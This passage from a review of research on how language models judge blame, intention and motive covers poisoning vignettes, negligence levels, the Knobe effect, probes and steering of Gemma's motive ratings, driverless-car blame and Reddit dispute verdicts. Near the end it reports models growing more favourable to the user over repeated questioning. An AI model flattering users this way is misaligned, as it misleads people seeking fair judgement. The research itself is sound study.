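The models' judgements seem to have depended on what the patient could reasonably have known, much as a court's do when it considers negligence. Hosseini and colleagues describe the result as greater sensitivity to what he knew, but that is the main difference between the first and second versions, and it barely affected the models' judgements. He is ignorant in both the second and third versions, which differ in whether he had a good excuse for it.

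If models treat avoidable ignorance almost like knowledge, they may excuse Grace when any visitor would have trusted the label, but blame her heavily when a quick check would have revealed the poison. People normally blame someone less for acting on an innocent belief, even if that person could have been more careful.

In other cases in the study, a person or an AI system had wrongly told the patient that the behaviour was safe, so the patient's false belief came from outside, like Grace's. Models judged these patients much like those who had no access to the facts, and the source of the advice made almost no difference. This is lenient, since a careful patient might trust some sources more than others.

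The comparison with people needs some caution. Young and Saxe's participants gave great weight to innocent beliefs, so the flat human ratings here cannot mean that people generally ignore what someone knew. People may consider Patient B's ignorance a weaker excuse because he mainly harms himself, over a long period, and the story is about sharing out a scarce kidney. The stories also state what he knew, so a model could adjust its ratings by recognising a phrase such as "did not know".

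### Carelessness and legal degrees of guilt

Criminal law distinguishes more states of mind between an innocent mistake and a deliberate killing than the Grace stories do. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) lists the questions a court may ask, including whether a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Another is whether he was wilfully blind, meaning he avoided finding out because he suspected that knowing would get him into more trouble. Ashton notes that a higher level of intent brings greater culpability and a heavier penalty, although legal systems define the levels differently.

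Grace would act purposely if she served the powder to kill her friend. She would act knowingly if she only wanted to use up the powder but was practically certain it would kill her friend. She would be reckless if she suspected poison and served it anyway. She would be negligent if she failed to notice a warning that a careful visitor would have read. She would be wilfully blind if she turned the label to the wall to avoid reading it.

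The difference between recklessness and negligence, for companies as well as individuals, is whether they knew about the risk. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives the example of a carmaker that tests its self-driving software only in sunny weather. If the company knows that the software makes many errors in simulated winter conditions and still uses it in snow, it is reckless. If nobody knew about the errors because the company had not taken proper care, we would call it negligent.

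No published study appears to have tested whether models of 2025 or 2026 grade guilt correctly across these levels when the act and the harm stay the same. However, *Enabling Discriminative Reasoning in LLMs for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2024) treats the mental state as a separate step, using a prompt that asks a model to infer from the facts of a case whether the defendant acted with direct intent, indirect intent or negligence. Like the reminders that helped models judge Mary's purchase of mouldy crisps, this step gives the model a finding about the person's mind before it reaches a verdict. The finding may still be wrong, for example if the model infers recklessness from the severity of an injury.

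There is more work on what counts as careful behaviour. Legal textbooks often explain negligence with the Hand formula, under which a person is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. For Grace, *B* is the trouble of fetching a sealed packet of sugar and *L* is a death, so even a small chance of poison would make her negligent.

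Ordinary people give more weight to whether someone did what others normally do than to the costs and benefits of a precaution. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) found the same priority in leading models. By that standard, Grace's defence would be that visitors generally trust a label on a container beside the coffee.

Arbel treated separate sessions as separate participants and randomly assigned each to one version of a case, so a model could not adjust its answers to look consistent across versions. This matters because GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 changed their answers considerably when they saw both outcomes. The human pattern also contradicts the textbook rule, so a model could not have produced it by reciting legal doctrine. However, its training text contains plenty of ordinary talk about carelessness, which it could reproduce without understanding what the person in the case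 was thinking.

The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters. Arbel reports that the models' numerical ratings exaggerated some effects and understated others. The studies of older models found the same pattern.

Another comparison suggests that models still give uniform answers. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 26 models 25 questions about reasonable amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They also surveyed 500 people, about half of whom answered the same questions while the rest gave ideal amounts. The models' answers roughly matched the human average but varied much less, and models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also favoured governments and companies more than people's did. The questions concern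 quantities, so they do not show how a model would judge someone who failed to meet the standard.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models about blame and punishment in stories of negligence, but it varied emotion rather than what the agent knew. With reasoning on, steering models towards anger tended to increase both blame and recommended punishment, as anger does in people. With reasoning off, the effect was weaker in some models and reversed in others. A model's judgement of the same careless act can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the act.

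### What each view predicts for the four Grace cases

The drunk-driver experiments vary the outcome and hold belief constant, while the kidney stories vary knowledge and hold the outcome constant. Comparing the two influences in one model requires varying both. No published study appears to have used the full design to test models from 2025 or 2026, so the table gives predictions. The last column instead describes how models should judge, according to those who reject agreement with people as the test of good judgement.

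| Case | If models have learned to judge by intent | If models match words to verdicts | If good reasons are the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral act** | Least blame | Little blame, unless the story contains alarming words | None, or a little if Grace should have checked |
| **Accidental harm** | Slightly more than for the neutral act | Little if the story says "she thought it was sugar", much more if readers have to infer it | The same carelessness as in the neutral act, whatever view of luck the model takes |
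| **Attempted harm** | Clearly more than for accidental harm | Much if the story says "she thought it was poison", less if readers have to infer it | Serious blame, because she meant to kill |
| **Intentional harm** | Most blame | Most blame | Serious blame, with the same intention as in the attempt |

The first two columns agree whenever the story states Grace's belief in familiar words. The experiment therefore needs a second set of stories in which readers must infer her belief, for instance from whether she could see the label. If a model's ratings followed her belief in both sets, the word-matching explanation would be much less plausible.

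The available evidence supports different predictions. The models of 2023 responded so strongly to bad outcomes that they might have blamed an accidental poisoner more than a failed murderer. The models in the kidney study were lenient towards people who could not have known the risk, which suggests they would excuse Grace if the label gave her no reason for doubt. Judgements of attempted harm are the hardest to predict, because none of these experiments includes someone who tries to hurt another person and fails.

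Researchers should present each case in a separate session, because a model that sees all four can make its ratings consistent. They should report results in points on the rating scale, since *d* can make a small difference look large when a model's answers barely vary. They should also ask about wrongness, negligence, blame and punishment separately. If a friend's death raised only the ratings of blame and punishment, the model would be showing moral luck of the human kind. If it also raised the rating of negligence, the model would be using the death as evidence that Grace had been careless, even though the label and everything she could see were the same.

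## Which intentions and motives models attribute

In the Grace stories, readers learn what Grace believed and can easily work out what she was trying to do. Real cases usually give less information. People may know that a manager approved a harmful project, or that a doctor reported a colleague, but they have to infer whether the manager meant to cause the harm and what the doctor's motive was, meaning his reason for acting. A model that judges such cases has to make the same inferences, and it may infer better or worse intentions and motives than people would.

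### Harmful and helpful side effects

In Joshua Knobe's best-known story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In a second version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent to that effect.

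In a study published in 2003, Knobe gave one version or the other to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Of those who read the harmful version, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 23 per cent of the others said that he helped it intentionally. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this experiment and a second one, in which 42 people read about a lieutenant whose order put his soldiers in danger or took them out of it. Of those who read the harmful version, 77 per cent said that he put the soldiers in danger intentionally, while 30 per cent of the others said that he took them out of danger intentionally. Psychologists call this pattern the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

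Researchers disagree about what this difference means, and some consider it a bias. The chairman foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it in both versions, so a judgement that depended only on his state of mind would be the same in both. On this account, people want to condemn him for the harm and describe his mind in a way that justifies it, as Alicke's participants did with the speeding driver.

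Knobe has defended the alternative, that morality is part of the ordinary concept of doing something intentionally. On this view, people who call the harm intentional are using the word correctly. A difference between the two versions supports him. The chairman who hears about the harm has a reason to stop and goes ahead anyway, so we can say he knowingly sacrificed the environment for profit. No similar description fits the chairman who hears about the benefit, because he has no such reason to ignore.

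One possible test is whether people withdraw their judgement after comparing the two versions. They should if it was a mistake, but not if it follows from what they mean by "intentionally". The answer determines whether a language model that shows the effect has picked up a human error or learned how people use the word. Even if the word's meaning is partly moral, a court may want a narrower finding about what the chairman was trying to achieve.

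### The effect before and after post-training

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) treat the effect as a bias and look for its origin. They compared the pre-trained and post-trained versions of several open models. Half of their 80 short stories had a harmful side effect and half had a helpful one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths.

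Each model rated every story 283 times. The human figures in the table come from an earlier study, in which 22 people rated 20 of the stories.

| | Gap before post-training | Harmful side effects, after | Helpful side effects, after | Gap after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
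| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Before post-training, no model rated harmful side effects more than about half a point above helpful ones. After post-training, every model showed a clear gap, and the two larger Gemma models showed a wider one than people did. Raimondi and colleagues treat the human figure only as a rough reference point, which is sensible because it comes from 22 participants.

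Besides making the models stricter about harm, post-training raised their intentionality ratings for helpful side effects in every model except the largest Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B's average rating for helpful side effects rose from 5.35 to 6.55, about two points above the human average. The model tends to call any foreseen effect intentional, and harmful effects more so. Its gap between harmful and helpful effects is smaller than people's, but given this tendency, the smaller gap does not mean that it judges more strictly by the agent's state of mind.

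Street suggested that models might pick up the side-effect effect from human writing. If we take these results at face value, training on human text was not enough for the effect to appear. Raimondi and colleagues propose that the tendency is latent after pre-training, and that post-training brings it out by rewarding consistent evaluations of the kind people prefer.

A simpler possibility is that the pretrained models were hardly answering the question. Whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of √10, so the average of 40 of them varies from run to run by √10/√40 = 0.5. The averages of the three main pretrained models varied by about 0.6. Unless ratings within a run tended to rise and fall together, the models' answers were scattered at least as widely as random numbers. A model that picks numbers almost at random will show no side-effect effect, whatever it has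 learned about intentions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these post-trained models have the effect, but weaker evidence that post-training created it.

Raimondi and colleagues used layer-patching to find out where in the network the effect arises. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations and passes them on. The researchers ran the same story through the pretrained and post-trained forms of a model, replaced the post-trained form's activations after one layer with those of the pretrained form, and let the remaining post-trained layers finish the calculation. They repeated this for every layer. Patching at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

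They conclude that a few middle and late layers contain the bias, and that patching one of them is enough to remove it. The method does not quite establish this. Replacing the activations after layer 15, for example, undoes the post-training of the first 15 layers together, because those activations carry the results of all the layers up to that point. And if the pretrained model gives nearly random ratings, its activations might remove the gap by making the answers less meaningful.

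Tests of general ability are evidence against an extreme version of this worry. Across four standard tests, the patched models scored on average only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points below the post-trained ones. But some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 56 to 46 per cent, while its score on a broad test of knowledge rose from 53 to 59 per cent. Both changes brought the model closer to its pretrained form, so the patch affected much more than its judgements of intention.

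All of these are small or medium-sized open models released in 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. Liu and colleagues reran 12 classic experiments, including Knobe's, on ten newer models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that the models' and people's answers support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. It averaged 0.46 across the four social-psychology experiments, which include Knobe's, although the models usually recognised the studies. The models tended either to reproduce a human effect closely or to miss it almost completely, so the average doesn't show whether they reproduced Knobe's.

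### Why a doctor reports a fraud

The chairman states his attitude, so readers only have to decide how to describe what he did. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story in which readers have to supply the motive themselves. The reader imagines being a doctor at a clinic where a colleague, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for services nobody provided. Another colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and, depending on the version, tells nobody, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper.

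The reader then rates 12 statements about Bauer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), three for each of four motives:

- Duty, for example that he wanted to do the right thing.
- Concern for others, for example that he wanted to help people.
- Self-interest, for example that he wanted to gain an advantage.
- Hostility, for example that he wanted to harm or humiliate others.

The story and the human ratings come from earlier research by Brotzeller and colleagues, with 867 participants in two samples. For each version, Wu and Shi had models answer as 200 invented survey participants with the ages, genders and student status of the human sample. They focused on Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, but also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and compared the results with earlier data on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B.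 The table shows by how many points the models' ratings differed from people's on the six-point scale when Bauer reported the fraud. The ranges cover the versions and models.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models | Five earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | −0.08 to +1.36 | Within 0.4 for the compliance office and the authorities; +0.47 to +1.21 for the newspaper | +0.37 to +2.14 |
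| **Concern for others** | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 | +0.59 to +2.40 |
| **Self-interest** | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 | −1.89 to −0.56 |
| **Hostility** | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 | −2.35 to −0.69 |

All ten models rated Bauer's motives more favourably than people did, with small exceptions for duty. The models came from several developers and included some of the strongest of 2026, although the Claude models answered with reasoning switched off or set low. Xiaoyan Wu received support from a research programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper states that Anthropic had no part in the study.

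Gemma's ratings were less favourable when Bauer told nobody. They were below people's on all four motives, including duty (by 0.37) and concern for others (by 0.85). Across versions, its ratings followed the same order as people's, with hostility highest when Bauer went to the newspaper and duty lowest when he told nobody.

In the earlier study, the five older models ranked the versions by Bauer's moral character in the same order as people did. A researcher who compared only those rankings would have concluded that the models understood him as people do.

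Rating scales list motives that a reader might not have thought of, so Wu and Shi also looked at free answers to a similar story, in which an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice. Brotzeller and colleagues had asked 201 people why Stephan acted as he did. People gave a hostile motive, such as revenge, in 8.5 to 16.3 per cent of answers, depending on the version of the story. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times per version, and gave a hostile motive in 0 to 1 per cent of completions.

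When the researchers added a sentence saying that Stephan held a grudge against his colleagues, the figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair in his flat, it stayed between 0 and 7 per cent. Gemma can evidently attribute hostility, but rarely does so without a reason in the text.

The free answers do not show the excess of virtuous motives found in the ratings. When Stephan reported the problem inside the company or to the regulator, people named duty in 72 to 74 per cent of answers, while Gemma named it in 35 per cent. Gemma named concern for others more often than people did when he reported internally (87 against 49 per cent), but less often when he went to the regulator (19 against 54). Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, classified all the answers without being told which came from people. Its percentages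 for the human answers correlated at 0.91 with those Brotzeller and colleagues had published, but it found duty more often than they had. The shortage of hostility is the more dependable result because it appears in both formats.

### Comparing a rating with an internal reading

A model that gives Bauer a low rating for hostility may represent little hostility in Bauer, or it may represent some and not report it, perhaps because post-training has taught it that accusing a whistleblower of malice is unacceptable. Similarly, a model that gives a high rating for duty may represent duty strongly, or it may represent it less strongly and inflate the rating. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish between these explanations in Gemma by reading its activations just before it produced a rating.

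The researchers trained a linear probe for each motive on 70 everyday events unrelated to medical fraud. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs has a dog, which the lease forbids. Each of four versions gives a different reason: Tom thinks people should follow rules, he is worried about the dog, he wants the tenant's larger flat, or he wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise. All four versions share a background that mentions the dog, the flat and the argument, so a probe has to respond to the stated motive. The researchers also included texts that mention a hostile motive only to deny it.

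A probe's output and a rating from 1 to 6 are in different units. To compare them, Wu and Shi converted each reading *r* to

(*r* − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀),

where *r*₁ is the average reading for everyday texts that state the motive and *r*₀ the average for texts that state its opposite. They paired duty with hostility, and concern for others with self-interest. A value of 1 for hostility thus means that Gemma treats Bauer like someone whose hostility the text states outright, and 0 that it treats him like someone who acts from duty. For Gemma's ratings, the distance from 0 to 1 corresponds to between 2.3 and 2.7 points on the original scale.

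The table gives the results for the two versions on which the researchers had agreed in advance to base their conclusions.

| Motive | Compliance office: internal reading | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: internal reading | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| **Concern for others** | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| **Self-interest** | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
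| **Hostility** | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings of Bauer's self-interest and hostility did not differ reliably from the internal readings. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma represents little of either motive in Bauer and that its ratings reflect this. The ratings exceeded the internal readings by about 0.5 to 0.6 of the scale for duty and by about 0.7 for concern for others. Wu and Shi conclude that the model's answers attribute more virtue to Bauer than it represents internally.

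A low internal reading is informative only if the probe would have detected the motive had it been there. When the researchers added that Bauer "wanted to harm Dr Schmitt", the internal reading for hostility rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, and the rating rose too. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The probe can therefore detect hostility that the text only implies.

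The probe for self-interest did less well on the same check. A sentence describing Bauer and Schmitt as rivals for a job raised Gemma's rating of self-interest by 0.50, but the internal reading by only 0.03. Either Gemma's ratings of self-interest depend on something the probe does not measure, or the probe misses self-interest that a reader has to infer. So the low internal reading for self-interest in the original story is weaker evidence than the low reading for hostility.

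The results also don't rule out a little suppression. The internal reading for hostility was 0.12 to 0.15 above the rating, which is the direction suppression would produce, and both estimates lie at the very edge of their 95 per cent intervals. If the difference is real, it corresponds to about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the six-point scale and would account for part of Gemma's shortfall from people of 0.47 to 0.97 points.

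A more serious problem with the claim that Gemma exaggerates duty is that the rating is also higher than the internal reading when the text states that Bauer acted from professional duty. In that version the internal reading was 0.84 to 0.92 and the rating 1.41 to 1.44, a difference of about 0.5 to 0.6. Gemma had no need to exaggerate there, because the text stated the motive. The difference stays constant whether or not the motive is stated, which suggests that the two scales may not match for this story. For instance, a reader might agree more strongly that Bauer "wanted to follow a moral obligation" simply because reporting medical fraud is a weightier duty than telling a landlord about a dog.

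The evidence is better for concern for others, where the internal reading was close to zero but the rating was about three-quarters of the way up the scale. But the probes learned from texts that stated motives outright. If they are less sensitive to inferred motives, any virtue the model inferred would look as if it was added at the last step.

Wu and Shi acknowledge that each probe reads a single direction, so a low reading does not mean the model has no information about the motive. They also acknowledge that the results depend on where the scale's zero is set, although two other zero points gave similar results for the benevolent motives and for hostility. They wrote the everyday texts themselves with help from language models, and three volunteers later identified the intended motive 98 per cent of the time.

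The main limit is that the internal readings come from only one model, with 12 billion parameters, because the method needs access to a model's activations. The other nine models show the charitable pattern in their ratings, but nobody knows whether they arrive at it the same way. The attempt to trace the pattern to post-training also failed, because the pretrained Gemma 4 12B barely distinguished texts that stated a motive from texts that stated its opposite. Its average ratings for the two differed by only about half a point, too little for a useful comparison with the post-trained model. This strengthens the suspicion that the pretrained models in the Knobe experiments were poor at using a rating scale.

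### Steering the motive

Wu and Shi also steered Gemma's activations. For each motive they replaced the activations **h** at the answer position with

**h** + α(**μ**ₘ − **μ**ₒ),

where **μ**ₘ is the average activation for everyday texts stating the motive and **μ**ₒ the average for texts stating its opposite. With α at 1, this adds the whole difference between the two kinds of text. They steered towards hostility and self-interest, and away from duty and concern for others, to see whether each rating would reach the human level.

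On average over all four versions, Gemma's ratings started 0.70 points below people's for hostility and 0.89 below for self-interest. Both rose smoothly with α, and they matched people's ratings at α = 0.88 for hostility and α = 0.92 for self-interest. Concern for others started 0.53 points too high and fell to the human level much sooner, at α = 0.27. Duty started 0.37 points too high and barely moved until α reached 0.8, then fell steeply. It matched people's ratings at α = 0.90 and was 0.80 points too low at α = 1.

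In an earlier test on the hostility ratings, steering with random directions of the same size left Gemma almost unable to answer with a number, so the effect depends on the direction and not just on disturbing the network. But the steering affected more than one motive. Raising hostility also raised self-interest, and vice versa, and both changes raised the rating for concern for others, which was already too high. When duty reached the human level, concern for others was 0.81 points below the human level. No single change reproduced all four human ratings.

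Raising Gemma's hostility rating by 0.70 points took a push almost as large as the whole difference between duty and hostility, whereas the texts themselves produced ratings more than two points apart. The direction affects the rating, but much of the rating seems to depend on something else.

Wu and Shi measured only how steering changed the ratings of motives. They did not test whether a more hostile Bauer would also receive more blame.

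### Whether charity is a mistake

Bauer is fictional, and nothing in the story settles why he acted. People's ratings don't settle it either, because people can attribute too much hostility to others, as psychologists have found in aggressive children and people with paranoia. If the models attribute less malice than people do, people may be attributing too much or the models too little.

Whether Gemma's answers are wrong depends on how they are used. Suppose that one in ten people who report a colleague want to hurt him. Someone asked for the most likely motive in a particular case should never answer "hostility" without further evidence, so for this purpose Gemma's rate of 0 to 1 per cent is about right. But a researcher who uses 100 completions to estimate what 100 survey participants would write would greatly underestimate how often people mention hostility, because about ten participants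 would mention it and Gemma might not mention it at all.

A charitable starting point also affects how much a judge should conclude from later evidence. If H is hostility and E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)].

If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely when the reporter is hostile as when they are not, someone who first put the chance of hostility at 10 per cent should raise it to about 53 per cent, but someone who started at 1 per cent should raise it to only 9 per cent. An overly charitable judge will therefore miss real malice most often when the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

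Gemma does not appear to weigh evidence in this way. If we treat the share of completions that name hostility as a probability, raising it from at most 1 per cent to at least 55 per cent would require evidence about 120 times as likely with hostility as without it. A grudge is much weaker evidence than that, since someone with a grudge may still report a real fraud because it is wrong. The comparison is rough, because one answer can name several motives. Still, the size of the increase fits the sceptical view that the model picks up a prominent cue in the text and builds its explanation around it.

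People might make the same jump. Readers tend to assume that a writer mentions a grudge for a reason, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman made the same point about labels. None of the human participants saw the version with the grudge, so the experiment cannot show whether Gemma reacted too strongly. A better test of accuracy would use real cases in which the motive later came out, for instance in court. Researchers could give models the facts known beforehand and check how often the motives they rated 10 per cent likely turned out to be the true ones.

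Wu and Shi argue that the two biases need different remedies. A developer could correct exaggerated virtue by adjusting the model's answers, but that would not supply a missing representation of malice. The distinction matters if the model has to reason about a reporter's motives. If the goal is only to match people's average ratings, adding or subtracting a fixed amount might be enough for either bias, provided the errors are consistent across stories.

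### Harsher verdicts on driverless cars

Models can also judge one kind of agent more harshly than another. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 on crashes caused by either a human driver or an automated driving system. The first story, in which a semi-automated car kills a pedestrian, came from a 2022 study in which 325 people in China judged it. They wrote a second story so that people's answers to it could not have been in the models' training data. In this story, a vehicle used by a supermarket swerves to avoid another car, goes out of control and kills someone on the pavement. They also gave the second story to 259 people. The table shows average blame from 1 to 10.

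| | Machine and its maker | Human driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crash, people | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 |
| First crash, GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 |
| New crash, people | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 |
| New crash, GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 |
| New crash, GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 |

People and GPT-4 blamed the machine more in both stories, while GPT-3.5 did so only in the new one. Chu and colleagues describe this as a bias against machines but leave open whether it is justified. People may reasonably distrust a new technology, or expect more of it than of a tired human.

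The questions also compared unlike parties, because people and models rated the driving system together with its manufacturer for the automated crash in the first story, but rated one driver for the other crash. A company that designs and sells a car has more opportunity to prevent a crash than a driver with a second to react. Under the theory of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, this would justify more blame for an unintentional harm.

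In the new story, GPT-4 was no harsher on the machine than people were, with an average rating of 6.72 against their 6.73. The gap between its ratings of the machine and the human driver was larger than people's because it gave the driver 3.80, where people gave 5.24. GPT-4's answers to this story could just as well show leniency towards an unlucky person, which would be more like the charitable view of Bauer than like hostility to machines. That explanation does not fit the first crash, where GPT-4 blamed the human driver more than people did.

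GPT-4's harsher treatment of machines does not seem to come from attributing bad intentions to them. In another experiment, Chu and colleagues used four accidents that began with bad luck, such as a falling tree or a dog running into the road. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful, less morally right and less intentional than the human driver's, each by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. American participants in an earlier study, by contrast, had rated the driverless car's action as more intentional. GPT-3.5 leaned the same way as GPT-4, but its difference was too small to be reliable.

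The models usually explained that driverless cars follow programmed algorithms and have no intentions or consciousness. That is a defensible reason for a low rating, and arguably a better answer than the human one. The models also tended to rate the car as less responsible than the human driver, whereas the American participants rated it as more responsible. One reason the models gave was that the car's developers and operators should share responsibility. In the other two experiments, the question named the machine and its maker together, and GPT-4 rated the pair as more responsible for causing the death than the human driver.

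People may blame machines more because they see the machine's action as more intentional. If GPT-4's ratings of intention are a fair guide, it blamed machines more for some other reason. Chu and colleagues conclude that similar verdicts may come from different processes. Their evidence is indirect, because they asked about intention in one set of accidents and about blame in others. To find out whether a current model blames a machine without attributing intention to it, researchers would have to ask about both intention and blame in the same crash, and name the manufacturer separately from the machine.

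## How far a model's verdict on blame can be relied on

People who ask a chatbot who was in the wrong rarely give it the whole story. They describe a quarrel with a flatmate or a slight from a colleague, and the chatbot doesn't get the other person's account. Platforms use models to help moderate posts, where the same words may be a threat or a joke depending on what the writer meant. Lawyers and computer scientists have also proposed using models to assist judges, and even to decide minor cases. In all these uses, someone may act on a verdict when neither they nor the model knows what the person being judged was thinking.

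### Disputes told by one party

Suppose Grace's friend survives the coffee and asks a chatbot, "My friend poisoned me, and now she claims she thought it was sugar. Is she to blame?" Every word may be true, but the friend has left out the label on the container, which matters more than anything else to how much blame Grace deserves. Grace would probably have mentioned the label first. The phrase "now she claims" also invites doubt about Grace.

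The model has to infer Grace's belief from an account by a friend with a grievance against her, so it has to consider the friend's mind as well as Grace's. A good judge would notice that the friend never mentions a label, though she would have had a strong reason to mention one that said "toxic". Suppose that the label was equally likely to say "sugar" or "toxic", and that an accuser would mention a "toxic" label 90 per cent of the time and a "sugar" label 30 per cent of the time. If the accusation mentions neither, the chance that the label said "sugar" is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88 per cent. A model that responds only to what the account says would miss the evidence in what the friend left out.

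A direct way to check for bias towards the narrator is to give a model each side's account of the same dispute. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which models read opposing framings of everyday disputes and affirmed both sides in nearly half of them.

Asking a model about the same event again can make its answers more favourable to the user, even when the user adds no facts. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, gave eight open models 604 invented episodes in which someone else's behaviour had several plausible explanations. A scripted user asked for explanations, then went back over the event three more times without adding facts, asking for a clearer answer in the last message. Another language model scored each explanation by how well it reflected on the narrator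 (−1, 0 or 1) and how firmly the response endorsed it (1/3, 2/3 or 1). The average product of the two scores, on a scale from −100 to 100 per cent, rose from 3.8 in the first answer to 17.7 in the last. When the user had also disclosed social anxiety, it rose from 5.2 to 23.4.

Some of the extra firmness came from the user's request for a clearer answer at the end. But when the user made the same request at the start of a conversation, the answers were less certain and less favourable to the narrator. The earlier messages therefore also had an effect, although they left the absent person's behaviour as ambiguous as before.

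### Rewording the story and the question

The fullest evidence on everyday disputes comes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 disputes posted there between January and March 2025 and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. They then had another model rewrite each dispute in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and thought all of them preserved the original conflict. In a smaller sample, the researchers left the story alone and changed how they asked for the verdict.

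| Change | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence added, altered or removed | 7.5 |
| A cue added, such as the narrator's view of who was right | 10.8 |
| Story retold in the first person, without the forum's language | 21.3 |
| Story retold in the third person | 27.3 |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8 |
| Instructions moved to a separate message for standing instructions | 22.5 |
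| No instructions, only the story | 55.0 |

Even when the story was unchanged, GPT-4.1's verdict varied across three runs in 3.9 per cent of disputes, and DeepSeek's in 13.4 per cent. Allowing for this variation, trivial edits had little effect on the verdicts, but retelling the story had a considerable effect.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the larger changes to narrative viewpoint. However, the first-person version kept the narrator's viewpoint and still changed 21.3 per cent of verdicts. Moving to the third person added only another six points. Most of the effect seems to come from losing the forum's vocabulary and its customary closing question, perhaps because the models had learned how that forum usually votes.

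They also conclude that the form of the question matters more than the form of the story. That comparison is less reliable, because they selected the smaller sample to have equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were by far the most stable. Verdicts that blamed nobody or everybody changed most often.

The direction of the changes matters more for users. When asked for the verdict first, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases. When given only the story, they did so in 9.2 per cent and gave no verdict in 21 per cent. Across all the changes to the instructions, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 went the other way. A language model sorted the free answers into categories. Two human annotators who checked a sample agreed on the exact category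 only 66 per cent of the time, but on whether the narrator was at fault 89 per cent of the time, so the shift in the narrator's favour is more reliable than the table's figure of 55 per cent.

Published verdicts usually come from prompts that force the model to choose. Typing a story into a chatbot is closer to the situation in the last row of the table, so the user can expect more sympathy than those verdicts suggest.

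Narrators who defend their own conduct are sometimes blamed more for it. In one dispute, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because it brings on her anxiety. Three of the four models at first found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him, although his act and motive were the same. Across all the disputes, such self-justification made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator alone (by 1.9 points). A sentence reporting that other people blamed the narrator had a larger effect (4.3 points). A judge may reasonably take other people's opinions into account, so a verdict that changes in response to them is not always wrong.

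### Changes in the facts and in the user

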